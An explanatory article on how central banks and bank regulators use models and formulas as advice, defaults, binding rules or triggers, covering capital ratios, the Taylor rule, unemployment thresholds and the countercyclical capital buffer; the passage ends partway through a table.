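# How central banks and regulators have used and limited algorithmic decision aids

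## What it means for a model to inform, constrain or make a decision

Central banks set interest rates and, in many countries, supervise banks. Other regulators have narrower jobs, such as setting how much capital a bank must hold, deciding whether a failing bank gets a public rescue, halting trading on a stock exchange, or licensing banks and nuclear power stations. The officials who make these decisions have used quantitative models for more than half a century, and the models now include AI. An algorithmic decision aid is any formula, statistical model or AI system whose output is used in an official decision, from a sum a clerk could do on paper to a large language model.

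A model's authority is separate from its quality, so a committee can ignore an excellent forecast while a crude ratio can stop a bank from paying dividends. Authority comes in four degrees. A model's output is *advice* when decision-makers may use or ignore it without giving a reason. It is a *default* when officials start from it and have to explain any departure. A *binding formula* fixes a legal requirement, such as how much capital a bank must hold. A *trigger* is a number that sets off an action without a new decision by an official. *Discretion* is officials' freedom to decide case by case, and an *override* is a human decision to depart from what a model, formula or trigger prescribes.

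### One bank, from 9% to 5%

A bank lends out mostly other people's money. The part that belongs to its owners, together with some long-term debt that ranks behind the depositors, is its capital, and losses eat into capital before they reach depositors. The capital ratio is capital divided by assets, usually after weighting the assets by risk. A risk weight is the percentage of an asset that counts in that division. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer for the US Congress, lists the American weights, and an invented bank can borrow them:

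| Asset | Amount ($m) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Claims on other US banks | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 600 | 50% | 300 |
| Loans to companies | 680 | 100% | 680 |
| Total | 1,580 | | 1,000 |

The bank has $90 million of common equity tier 1 (CET1), the strongest kind of capital, which consists mainly of shares and retained profits. It also has $15 million of additional tier 1 bonds, $20 million of weaker capital known as tier 2, and $1,455 million of deposits. Its CET1 ratio is $90 million divided by $1,000 million of risk-weighted assets, or 9%. Then some companies default, and the bank writes off $42 million of loans. The loss reduces both CET1 and risk-weighted assets by $42 million, so the ratio falls to 48 divided by 958, or 5.0%.

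Suppose that before the defaults, with the ratio still at 9%, the supervisor's staff run a forecasting model that estimates a one-in-three chance of the ratio dropping below 7% within a year. The supervisor may summon the bank's managers or file the estimate and do nothing. The estimate is advice, and much of central banking uses models this way. *The Role of Models and Probabilities in the Monetary Policy Process* (Sims, 2002) drew on interviews at the Swedish Riksbank, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve. At all four, "subjective" forecasting by sector experts played an important role alongside the formal models. Rate-setting committees also mostly receive the Taylor rule, a formula that computes an interest rate from inflation and the state of the economy, as advice.

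The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which national authorities agree common standards for banks, has those authorities consider an extra capital buffer when credit in the economy grows too fast. A formula comparing credit with national income gives them a default size for the buffer. The Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* calls this guide a "useful starting reference point" and says authorities should disclose it regularly, so outsiders can see when the decision differs from it. If the guide indicates a buffer of 1% but the authority chooses zero and explains why, limits on a bank's dividends begin at a common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio of 7%, instead of the 8% that would apply if the authority had followed the guide.

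Regulators have long used binding formulas. Under the Basel standards, a bank's common equity tier 1 capital (CET1) must be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, CET1 plus additional tier 1 at least 6%, and total capital at least 8%. A bank therefore needs $4.5 million of CET1 for $100 million of company loans, $2.25 million for the same amount of mortgages, and none for Treasury bonds. No official assesses the individual loan. Such a formula is binding because the law requires it, however accurate it is. In 1983 a US federal appeals court ruled that weak capital ratios alone did not justify a cease-and-desist order against a bank. Congress responded that November by giving supervisors clear authority over capital levels, according to the Congressional Research Service.

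Once the ratio falls below 7%, the bank must keep 40% of its earnings. That share rises to 60% when the ratio reaches 6.375%, 80% at 5.75% and 100% at 5.125%. At 5.0%, the bank can't pay dividends or discretionary bonuses, or buy back shares. Under the Federal Reserve's version of the rule, in the eCFR (the online code of US federal regulations), a bank likewise "shall not make distributions" above a maximum amount.

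The bonds, assumed here to follow European rules, contain a second trigger. According to the Bank for International Settlements, regulators created these bonds after the 2008 crisis to absorb losses while a bank is still running. Once the ratio falls below the level written into the bond, commonly 5.125%, the bank has to write the bonds down or convert them into shares. The European rule, *Additional Tier 1 capital* (2019), requires it to write down or convert at least enough to restore the ratio to 5.125%, or the whole bond if that is not enough. For the invented bank, the minimum is about $1.1 million. The bank informs its supervisor immediately but does not need the supervisor's approval.

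The consequences of a capital ratio falling to 5% depend on which ratio it is. Under the US scheme for weak banks, a bank with a CET1 ratio of 5% still counts as "adequately capitalized", but a *total* capital ratio of 5% would make it "significantly undercapitalized" and subject to much harsher restrictions. Triggers also leave some discretion. The Basel standards let supervisors decide, case by case, how long a bank may stay in the zone of restricted payouts, and a bank that wants to pay out more can raise the difference from private investors.

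### The case for binding rules

A formula treats two banks with the same balance sheet alike, and a banker can work out in advance what it will require. It is also harder to lobby than a person, although the people who write it can still be lobbied. Politicians have reason to lobby because they like cheap credit before elections and dislike seeing a local bank shrink. The central bank may also have its own interests. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* reports an argument by Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan that discretion lets the central bank run inflation too high in order to gain revenue from creating money.

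Milton Friedman's *The Role of Monetary Policy* (1968) made the best-known proposal for constraining officials. The Federal Reserve would announce a steady growth rate for the quantity of money and keep to it. Friedman suggested roughly 3 to 5% a year for currency plus all commercial bank deposits, but thought the exact figure less important than having a known one. He argued that officials have limited knowledge and that their decisions take six to fifteen months to affect the economy, so officials who respond to current conditions tend to tighten or loosen too much. By his account, the Federal Reserve was right to tighten in 1966 and right to reverse afterward, but went too far both times.

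Wise officials with discretion can choose steady money growth if it is a good policy, and they can still do something else when circumstances change. Fischer (1988) notes that until 1977 this argument made discretion look superior to any rule.

In 1977, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* made an argument for rules that holds even if officials are wise, well informed and honest. It starts from the fact that people act on what they expect the government to do later. In its simplest example, society would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, the best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A declared policy of never building dams would keep the plain empty if people believed it, but nobody does, because breaking it becomes the sensible choice once the houses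 are built. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best plan stops being the best choice after people have acted on it. Rescues of failing banks raise the same problem, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a primer, describes bank regulation as one of the idea's main applications.

For monetary policy, Kydland and Prescott used the equation u = n + λ(e − x), where u is unemployment, n the "natural" rate to which it tends, x inflation and e the inflation people expect. Inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expect, and each extra point lowers it by λ points. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose λ is 0.5 and the loss to society is half the square of inflation plus eight times unemployment.

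If people expect no inflation, an official who creates 4% inflation adds 8 to society's loss but subtracts 16 by cutting unemployment two points. Inflation of 4% reduces the total loss the most. But people can work this out too, so they expect 4%. Inflation then no longer surprises them, unemployment returns to n, and society bears the loss of 8 with no benefit. Cutting inflation to zero while people expect 4% would subtract 8 but add 16 by raising unemployment two points, so the official has no reason to do it. A binding rule of zero inflation would give the same unemployment without the inflation.

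The result holds only if people anticipate policy fairly well and officials are tempted to push unemployment below its natural rate. Hetzel (2019), in *Rules vs. Discretion Revisited*, argues that the Federal Reserve's independence addresses this temptation by shielding the committee that sets interest rates from short-term politics. Unlike a rule, independence leaves the committee's discretion in place. Hetzel, a retired Federal Reserve economist, adds that independence has not prevented serious mistakes.

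### The case for discretion

A rule covers only the situations its designers had in mind. Allan Sproul, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said of Friedman's scheme that "Money will not manage itself" (quoted by Hetzel). The trigger in the invented bank's bonds has this weakness because it depends on a capital ratio. A bank can also fail because depositors withdraw their money, which can happen in days while the reported ratio still looks healthy. Analysts at ING, a Dutch bank, regard most such triggers as more or less obsolete for this reason.

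Friedman's own rule did badly once central banks tried something like it. In the early 1970s many of them adopted targets for money growth, each choosing the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures that had become targets. *Goodhart's law*, his own account, reposted in 2018, quotes what he then said at a conference in Sydney, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He meant the remark half as a joke and based it on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Friedman eventually told the Financial Times that using the quantity of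 money as a target "has not been a success", in an interview quoted by both the Hayek Center (2003) and the Mises Institute's *Friedman changes his mind*.

The invented bank's capital ratio illustrates the law. When the ratio is 5.0%, the bank sells $100 million of company loans at book value and uses the proceeds to buy assets with a risk weight of 20%. Its capital is unchanged, but its risk-weighted assets fall from $958 million to $878 million, so the ratio rises to nearly 5.5%. If the bank does this early enough, the ratio never falls to the trigger in its bonds. This is harmless if the new assets are as safe as their weight implies. Before 2008, however, banks bought highly rated mortgage securities partly because these paid more than other assets with the same weight, and the losses were far larger than the weight implied. US rules therefore add a leverage ratio, which ignores risk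 weights. Officials can also make a measure less reliable. Goodhart points out that authorities who have announced a target want to show that they met it, and may be lenient with a firm that is gaming the number.

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) gave a more general reason to distrust models as tools for controlling an economy, now called the *Lucas critique*. A model estimated from past data describes how people behaved under past policy. When policy changes, people's best response changes, and so do the model's coefficients. Suppose output rises above its trend by half a percentage point for each point of unexpected inflation. While inflation averages 2% and people expect 2%, a statistician will find that the equation 0.5 × inflation − 1 closely fits output's percentage deviation from trend. A government using this equation predicts that 6% inflation will raise output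 2% above trend, and adopts 6% as its policy. People come to expect 6%, the −1 in the equation becomes −3, and output returns to its trend.

The Lucas critique is a much weaker objection to using models for forecasting. Lucas thought it only occasionally mattered for short-term predictions, and he praised the forecasting record of the models he criticized. A model can therefore be useful as advice but unfit to serve as a binding formula. Good past predictions do not establish that it is fit for that role, because they come from a time when nobody had a reason to act on the model's output.

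Lucas argued that people can adapt in a predictable way only to a policy they understand, so economists can compare announced, stable rules but have no scientific way to evaluate unannounced decisions. He therefore did not conclude in favour of discretion. He allowed that a gifted official might do better than any rule, but said nobody could establish this from data. The critique weakens the case for rules derived from old data, but it also supports telling the public what the rule is.

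Both camps also appeal to accountability. A legislature can question a named official, but an official who must follow a formula can always answer that the formula produced the result. US law lets regulators set bank capital at the level they find "necessary and appropriate", and they must then defend that level. On the other side, Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a departure, and Friedman complained that the official description of monetary policy amounted to "trust us". A default partly meets both complaints if officials publish the number and their reason for departing from it.

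Hardly anyone in this debate wants rules that allow no exceptions. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after a two-year delay, which would make discretion nearly impossible. Yet they wanted changing the rules to be slow and difficult "in all but emergency situations", and did not say who would declare an emergency. Hetzel also favours rules, but considers a numerical rule that eliminates all discretion unfeasible, and instead asks the Federal Reserve to state openly how it responds to news about the economy and to explain when that changes.

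## Interest rates: forecasts and policy rules as advice to committees

The US Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets eight times a year to decide on the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Before each meeting, its members receive a forecast, a set of simulations and the results of several formulas, all of which are advice they can ignore. Since 2012 there have been two notable attempts to tie interest-rate votes more closely to a number, one by central banks and one by members of the US Congress.

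### From the data to the vote

From the late 1960s until 1996, the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy was MPS, which had about 125 estimated equations. Its successor, FRB/US, started with about 30. Reifschneider, Stockton and Wilcox explain in *Econometric Models and the Monetary Policy Process* (1996) that the staff replaced MPS partly because of how it handled expectations. People in MPS extrapolated from the past, so a rise in interest rates had the same effect whether the public thought it would last for months or for years. In FRB/US, the staff can choose what people expect, but simulations are sure to be stable only if people expect the central bank to follow some explicit rule in the long run.

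Staff economists, rather than either model, produced the forecast that the committee saw. A coordinator first circulated a set of assumptions, usually including an unchanged federal funds rate for the next six to eight quarters. Economists who each followed one part of the economy, such as business investment or wages, then revised their projections, consulting a collection of small models. The coordinator added up the projections and sent back the total, and the economists kept adjusting until the numbers stopped changing.

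The staff used FRB/US to check their own forecast. They calculated the *add-factors*, the amounts they would have to add to the model's equations to make it reproduce that forecast. If an equation gives 3% growth in consumer spending and the staff expect 2%, the add-factor is minus one percentage point. A large add-factor marks a disagreement that needs an explanation. After a very large shock, repeated small adjustments to the forecast would converge too slowly, so the staff could take a new starting point from the model and apply their judgement to that.

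Reifschneider and colleagues' best argument for this mixture of models and judgment comes from the recession of 1990–91. Business contacts kept telling the Federal Reserve that banks were unusually reluctant to lend, possibly because of new capital standards, and that households and firms were holding back spending to repair their finances. The standard models of the time, including the Federal Reserve's own, did not include these forces as influences on economic output. The staff changed their analysis to account for them anyway, which they could not have done if they had been required to use the model's forecast unaltered.

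The finished forecast goes to the committee in a briefing document called the Tealbook, which replaced two separate books, the Greenbook and the Bluebook, in 2010. *I'd rather have Bob Solow than an econometric model, but* (Fischer, 2017), a speech by the Federal Reserve's then vice chair, describes what happens next. The second part of the Tealbook usually contains three policy options, labelled A, B and C from loosest to tightest, each with a draft public statement. The governors (at most seven) and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks all discuss the options, but only the governors and five of the presidents vote. The staff analyse the options without recommending one. According to Reifschneider and colleagues, members differ too much about objectives for anyone to write down the goal that an "optimal" interest rate would serve.

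Fischer follows one decision through this process. In August 2011 the federal funds rate had been near zero for more than two and a half years, and unemployment was above 9%. The outlook had worsened over the summer. The staff now expected the rate to stay near zero nine months longer than they had in June, and an FRB/US simulation of the best available policy put the first increase about a year later than before. The committee could not cut the rate any further, so it replaced its promise of very low rates "for an extended period" with a promise of very low rates "at least through mid-2013". The committee approved the change by seven votes to three, and longer-term interest rates fell.

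The simulation supported a longer period at zero but did not determine the date or the wording. Fischer credits deliberation, historical parallels, staff forecasts and the leadership of Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chair. He says rules and simulations are "rarely the full justification" for a decision. The title of his speech comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who said he would rather have his colleague Robert Solow than a model, but would rather have Solow with a model than without one.

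*To change or not to change* (Goutsmedt, Sergi and colleagues, 2023) uses the Bank of England's archives and 30 interviews to trace how the Bank came to a similar arrangement in a different way. The Bank acquired its first in-house model in 1972, a copy of one from the London Business School. The government set interest rates until 1997, and the Bank wanted the model partly to have its own numbers when it argued with the Treasury. The model had several hundred equations and treated beer separately from wine and spirits. When Margaret Thatcher's government adopted targets for money growth in 1980, the Bank's economists kept a main model in which money hardly affected prices, and studied money in a small separate model.

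After 1992 the government gave the Bank of England an inflation target to monitor and then, in 1997, control of interest rates. The Bank now had to publish inflation forecasts and defend them. Mervyn King, its chief economist, wanted a model small enough that policymakers could understand what drove its results. The model his staff built in the mid-1990s had about 20 behavioural equations, down from 134 in the previous one. The Bank replaced its model again in 2003 and 2011. The 2011 model, COMPASS, is a *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) model, in which households and firms plan ahead and random shocks disturb their plans. Economists had favoured this type partly as an answer to the Lucas critique, but when the Bank adopted COMPASS, critics were blaming such models for leaving out banks and missing the financial crisis.

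King and his staff told the public that the forecasts came from a "suite of models" rather than a single model. In interviews decades later, a Bank executive called the suite "a complete scam", and a staff economist called it "an ambition, but never the truth". These are anonymous recollections of the 1990s, but they are a reason to be cautious about any institution's own account of how its models affect its decisions.

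The sector experts in Sims's 2002 interviews had an advantage over models mostly in the near term, because they could use news that had not yet reached the official statistics. Models were more useful further ahead, where people lose track of how one part of the economy affects another. Sims preferred the experts to the models, and judged that the changes in central bank models since the 1970s had been "more regress than progress". He explained why in *Monetary Policy Models* (2007). Central banks were estimating their large models one equation at a time, or in small groups, and never checked the probabilities implied by the whole model against the data. The models therefore lacked the measure of reliability that policymakers need when weighing a model against their own judgement. Sims saw an improvement at the Swedish Riksbank, which in 2007 began to use a model that does produce probabilities,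 although the bank's published margins of error still came mainly from past forecast errors.

Jon Faust, a Federal Reserve economist, doubted that better statistics would remove the need for judgement. In *Is Applied Monetary Policy Analysis Hard?* (2005), he compared monetary policy with chess. Nobody has solved chess, and the programs that play it well look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with an improvised formula. Faust argued that a model that is "grossly deficient" in this way can still give useful advice. He asked only that economists who offer such advice list the model's deficiencies and explain how each affects the advice.

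### The Taylor rule

The formula that committees see most often comes from Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*:

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the federal funds rate in percent, π is inflation over the past four quarters, and y is the *output gap*, the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its trend. The first 2 is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that Taylor assumed for an economy in balance, and the second is a 2% inflation target.

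Suppose inflation is 3% and output is 1% below trend. The rule gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 − 0.5, or 5%. If inflation then rises to 4%, the rule gives 6.5%. The interest rate rises 1.5 points for a one-point rise in inflation, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms, which restrains spending. Taylor chose round numbers to make discussion easy, but the formula closely matched the Federal Reserve's actual decisions from 1987 to 1992, except after the 1987 stock market crash, when the Federal Reserve cut rates.

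Taylor did not want anyone to follow the formula mechanically, and he used the oil shock of 1990 to show why. Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, and the monthly average price of oil rose from $17 a barrel in July to $36 in October. Economists expected prices to rise sooner than output would fall, so the formula, applied literally, implied a higher interest rate. Taylor thought an increase would be wrong because the rise in oil prices looked temporary. The price for immediate delivery had gone up by about $25, but the price for delivery in December 1991 had gone up by only about $4. He proposed only that the staff add the formula to the committee's briefing books, "at least on an experimental basis", alongside the forecasts and other material.

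The Tealbook now includes several such rules, and their prescriptions differ. In April 2011, according to Fischer, three mainstream rules differed substantially on how long the federal funds rate should stay near zero and how fast it should rise afterwards. A committee therefore has some room to choose a rule that supports its decision.

A larger difficulty is that the committee doesn't know π and y when it votes. Statisticians publish figures for output and prices after the quarter has ended and revise them for years, and the trend in output is always an estimate. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, computed the Taylor rule for 1987 to 1992 from the Greenbook figures that the staff had at the time. In the example above, the committee believes that inflation is 3% and output is 1% below trend, so the rule gives 5%. If later data put inflation in that quarter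 at 3.4% and output at 1% *above* trend, the rule gives 6.6%.

The Taylor rule's prescriptions from the data available at the time differed from those based on revised data by as much as almost two percentage points, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.58 points. Revisions within the first year reached 1.7 points. The rule's well-known fit to the Federal Reserve's behaviour was also weaker with the data available at the time. Applied to the Federal Reserve staff's own figures, the rule would have predicted the federal funds rate less accurately than assuming no change from one quarter to the next.

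Data revisions can even reverse the interpretation of an episode. In revised data, the federal funds rate in 1992 was below the rate prescribed by the Taylor rule, which observers explained as sensible help for an economy still short of credit. But in the data available at the time, the funds rate was above the prescribed rate throughout the year, because the recovery looked much weaker than it does in later figures.

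The 1970s are a more serious case. Orphanides (2002) argues that American policy in that decade, which ended in high inflation, can be reconciled with a forward-looking version of the Taylor rule. Officials wrongly believed that the economy was running far below its capacity. If a committee estimates that output is 6% below trend when it is only 1% below, the formula gives an interest rate 2.5 percentage points too low. A law requiring officials to follow the rule would not have corrected their estimate of the output gap.

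### Thresholds for unemployment

The FOMC twice extended the date in its August 2011 promise, finally to mid-2015. The public could read each extension as a promise of more support or as a sign that the committee had become more pessimistic. In December 2012 the committee replaced the date with conditions. It would keep the federal funds rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, provided that it projected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and that the public's long-term inflation expectations stayed stable.

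The Bank of England followed in August 2013, when its Monetary Policy Committee said it would not raise its rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. The promise could lapse if inflation was forecast to be 2.5% or more in 18 to 24 months, if inflation expectations drifted, or if the Bank's financial stability committee found that low rates had become a significant danger.

Both central banks described these numbers as thresholds, not triggers. Unemployment of 6.4% would end the promise not to raise the interest rate and return the committee to deciding case by case, whereas a trigger would have required an increase. The promise therefore kept the committee only from raising rates, and only for a limited time, and it was backed only by the committee's own reputation.

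Unemployment fell much faster than expected. The Bank of England had thought that it would probably not reach 7% until about the middle of 2016, but figures published in April 2014 put it at 6.9%. The Bank had already replaced the threshold in February with looser guidance about the amount of spare capacity in the economy. In the United States, unemployment had fallen to 6.7% by December 2013. The FOMC said that month that it expected to keep rates near zero well after unemployment fell below 6.5%, and in March 2014 it removed the 6.5% threshold from its statement.

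Neither committee broke its promise, but the Federal Reserve first raised rates in December 2015, with unemployment at 5%, and the Bank of England in November 2017, with unemployment below 4.5%. Anyone who had used the thresholds to predict the first increase would have been wrong by more than a year in the United States and more than three years in Britain. The committees had chosen unemployment as a measure of slack, and slack turned out to be larger than that measure implied. Many Americans had stopped looking for work and so weren't counted as unemployed. In Britain, firms hired quickly while productivity and wages hardly grew. Unemployment had stopped being a good measure of what the committees cared about, though not through Goodhart's law, since nobody had gamed the figure. Because it was a threshold, the committees could say so and stop relying on it.

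### A bill for a published rule

Some members of Congress had long been impatient with the Federal Reserve's discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *Formulation of Monetary Policy by the Federal Reserve*, written while Taylor was a Treasury official, noted that some members were looking for alternatives and that "a surprising number of economists" would prefer a simple rule. In November 2015 the House of Representatives passed the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization (FORM) Act by 241 votes to 185.

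The bill would have required the Federal Reserve to send Congress, within 48 hours of each meeting, a formula of its own choosing that described how it set interest rates. The Fed would also have had to compare that formula with a "reference policy rule", which was Taylor's equation written out in words, with the same coefficients. Because the Fed would have had to explain any differences, Taylor's equation would have become a default rather than advice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would have checked compliance. If it found that the Fed had not complied, it would have audited monetary policy, and the Fed chair would have had to testify.

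Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, objected in testimony and in a letter to the leaders of the House. She argued that no simple formula accounts for everything that matters to a decision, and that following one like Taylor's would have meant higher rates and fewer jobs during the slow recovery after 2008. She also thought the audits would lead Congress to second-guess individual interest rate decisions, exposing them to short-term political pressure.

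Taylor and other supporters replied that the bill did not require the Federal Reserve to follow any formula. The Fed would choose its own, and could change it or depart from it as long as it gave a reason. They were right about the text of the bill, which answers much of the first objection but less of the second. A requirement to explain is mild when the Fed answers only to the public, but much less so when a failure to comply triggers an audit. Supporters could respond that a central bank with a good reason for departing from a formula has little to fear from stating it.

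Economists have also disagreed about what makes policy predictable. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland accept that in any one economic model the best policy responds to every variable and every shock. But they doubt that a real central bank could carry out such a policy, so they look for a simple rule that works tolerably well in many models. Some years earlier, Sims had asked whether the public would have more confidence in a Taylor rule with coefficients to four decimal places or in the Riksbank's reports, which show the interest rate paths the bank rejected as well as the one it chose, and explain why its projections have changed. He preferred the reports because he thought they were easier to understand and more likely to survive unusual conditions.

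The Senate never passed the bill. In 2017 the Federal Reserve began including in its regular report to Congress the interest rates that several policy rules prescribed. This provided some of the comparison the bill would have required, but the Fed did not have to explain after each meeting why its decision differed from the rules.

The inflation that began in 2021 gave the supporters their best example. At the end of that year US inflation was close to 6%. With output on trend, the Taylor rule gives 2 + 6 + 2, or 10%, but the Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero until March 2022. *John Taylor and the Revival of the Rules-versus-Discretion Debate* (Clerc, 2026) reviews three volumes on the subject that Taylor and two colleagues edited between 2023 and 2025, the first of them called *How Monetary Policy Got Behind the Curve*. Yet the Federal Reserve waited in 2021 mainly because the rise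 in prices looked temporary, the same argument Taylor had made about oil in 1990 for overriding the rule. The argument was sound in 1990, as oil became cheaper the next year, but following it in 2021 was damaging because inflation kept rising. The committee could not have used the formula in either case to tell whether the rise was temporary.

### Whether judgement adds value

If committees use their discretion well, their judgement should add something to what the staff give them. Christina and David Romer tested this in *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008). Twice a year the Federal Reserve had published a range of its policymakers' forecasts for inflation, unemployment and growth, and the staff's forecasts for the same periods became public some years later. The Romers estimated how much weight each forecast should get in predicting the actual outcome. For inflation and unemployment, the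 best prediction relied on the staff's forecast and almost ignored the committee's. If the staff expected inflation of 3% and the committee 3.5%, the best prediction was about 3%. The result for growth was similar but weaker. The Romers also found signs that the committee acted on its differences with the staff, so those differences may have moved interest rates without adding useful information.

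The Romers compared two groups of people rather than a model with people, because the staff, who work on forecasts full time, also use judgement and reach their forecast through the rounds of negotiation described above. After 1991, the staff's advantage over commercial forecasters also shrank, and remained only for inflation over very short horizons.

The comparison also has a technical flaw. Fischer points out that each committee member makes a projection assuming that policy follows the path he or she considers appropriate, which may not be the path the committee will take. The staff have often assumed an unchanged interest rate. The two forecasts are therefore not fully comparable, although it is hard to see why that alone would make one of them nearly worthless.

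Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent went further in *A Defense of the FOMC* (2012). They suggested that the committee's numbers were never meant as predictions. A policymaker who distrusts the staff's model may ask what would happen if it were wrong in the most damaging way, and then choose an interest rate that would be tolerable even in that case. Such a committee can believe that inflation of 3% is most likely, publish 3.5%, and be right to set policy with 3.5% in mind. On this view, the committee's numbers should not be judged by their accuracy as forecasts.

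Ellison and Sargent showed that such a committee would produce the pattern that the Romers found, but not that the actual members thought this way. Deliberate caution is hard to distinguish from poor forecasting using the forecasts alone. The Federal Reserve also presented these numbers to Congress as its policymakers' expectations, so if they were worst cases, as Ellison and Sargent's defence implies, the public was misinformed about what the committee expected.

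Alex Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, David Papell and Ruxandra Prodan also tested judgement, using the economy's performance rather than forecasts, in *Deviations from Rules-Based Policy and Their Effects* (2014). They measured how far the federal funds rate had been from the Taylor rule since the 1960s and used a statistical test for breaks to divide the period, so that knowledge of the outcomes could not influence the dates. With Taylor's original formula, policy was close to the rule until 1974 and from 1985 to 2000, and far from it from 1974 to 1985 and from 2001 to 2013. The economy did better in the periods close to the rule by every measure of loss they tried, which combined inflation and unemployment in different ways.

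Causation can also run the other way. Oil shocks and financial crises hurt the economy and also give committees reasons to depart from a formula. The period after 2001 includes the crisis of 2008, when the rule could prescribe an interest rate below zero, which the Federal Reserve could not set. *Historical Performance of Rule Like Monetary Policy* (2023) examines this problem in nine countries, using the data policymakers had at the time. More rule-like policy again went with greater stability, mainly of inflation. The timing of the breaks, and tests of whether changes in policy came before changes in stability, pointed to policy as a cause. But a committee may depart from the rule because it expects trouble, so the order of events does not quite establish that policy was the cause.

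The classification of the 1970s is also open to doubt. Orphanides found that policy in that decade was compatible with a version of the Taylor rule when he used officials' own estimates of the output gap. Whether the worst decade counts against discretion or against the rule therefore depends on whose estimates one uses. The evidence favours policy that responds to inflation in a regular way, but it gives much less support to any particular formula, and nobody has tested a committee legally bound to one.

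### The Bernanke review

British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above anything the Bank of England had forecast a year earlier. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, to review how it made its forecasts. His *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) found that their accuracy had worsened sharply, but about as much as that of other central banks and private forecasters facing the same shocks. He was more critical of the Bank's forecasting tools. COMPASS, its main forecasting model, had serious shortcomings, some of the software was badly out of date, and staff spent much of their time on makeshift repairs. Add-factors, the manual adjustments staff make to a model's forecasts, can hide such problems because they correct one forecast but leave the faulty equation in place for the next.

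Bernanke's 12 recommendations included modernizing the Bank's software and replacing or thoroughly overhauling COMPASS. He also advised the Bank to drop its *fan charts*, which since 1996 had shown the forecast as a widening band of probabilities, and to rely less on a single central forecast when explaining its decisions. He wanted it to publish scenarios instead, showing what would happen to inflation, and how policy might respond, if wages or energy prices differed from the forecast.

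The forecasting specialists Kourentzes and Fildes, in *Beyond the Numbers*, call the review too narrow and say it neglected an established literature on forecasting in organizations. They think that relying on one family of models builds in shared errors, and would like central banks to use very different kinds side by side, including machine learning. Their main objection is to the scenarios, because forecasters have not agreed on how to construct or check them, or on what a set of them represents. Outcomes can reveal that a probability band was too narrow, but the fact that a scenario did not happen does not show whether it was a good one. A badly chosen set may only reinforce what the committee already believes.

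The Bank accepted the recommendations and began by changing what it publishes. In November 2024 its quarterly report set out three cases for how long high inflation might persist, and committee members referred to them when explaining their votes. The May 2025 report added two scenarios to the central forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more stubborn inflation. Since November 2025 the minutes have included a named statement from each of the nine members.

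## The countercyclical capital buffer: a formula as the starting point

Central banks and regulators did agree to start from a formula in one area, the countercyclical capital buffer. The Basel Committee adopted this buffer against credit booms in 2010, after a financial crisis in which banks short of capital had cut their lending. Banks build it up during a boom and can use it when the boom ends. A formula called the buffer guide gives its default size.

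The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) distinguishes the buffer's purpose from that of other capital requirements. The minimum ratios and a permanent buffer of 2.5% are there to keep each bank solvent. The countercyclical buffer should leave banks as a group with enough capital to keep lending through a crisis, and any restraint on the boom itself is a side benefit. (The stress capital buffer, which the Federal Reserve sets for each large US bank, is a different requirement.)

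Limits on the invented bank's dividends begin when its common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio falls below 7%. A buffer of 2% would raise that threshold to 9%, which was the bank's ratio before the defaults. If the authority then cuts the buffer to zero, the bank can lose a little over $20 million before the limits apply. Authorities announce increases up to 12 months ahead, so that banks have time to raise the capital, but cuts take effect immediately. A bank that lends in several countries holds a weighted average of their buffers.

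### From credit to a buffer

The authority first divides credit by GDP. Credit here means all borrowing by households and non-financial firms, including bonds and loans from foreign or non-bank lenders. The definition is broad because banks can suffer from a lending boom even if others did most of the lending. It also gives some protection against Goodhart's law, since moving loans from banks to other lenders doesn't lower the figure.

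Credit has grown faster than GDP for decades in many countries, so the authority next estimates a trend. It uses the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which takes the credit-to-GDP ratio c in each quarter and finds the trend μ that minimises

Σ(cₜ − μₜ)² + λ Σ[(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ) − (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows when the trend is far from the data, and the second grows when the trend bends. A higher λ, the smoothing parameter, gives a straighter trend. Economists usually set λ at 1,600 to separate business cycles from the trend in quarterly data. The Basel Committee chose 400,000, which suits credit cycles about four times as long as business cycles. The filter is also *one-sided*, meaning that it calculates the trend for each quarter using only data up to that quarter, as an official deciding at the time would have to.

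The credit-to-GDP gap is the ratio minus its trend, in percentage points. The guide is 0% for a gap of 2 or less and 2.5% for a gap of 10 or more. In between, it is 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8, so a gap of 6 gives 1.25%. The Basel Committee calculated the gap for the United Kingdom before and during the financial crisis, and applying the formula gives the last column:

| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Buffer guide |
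|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0% |
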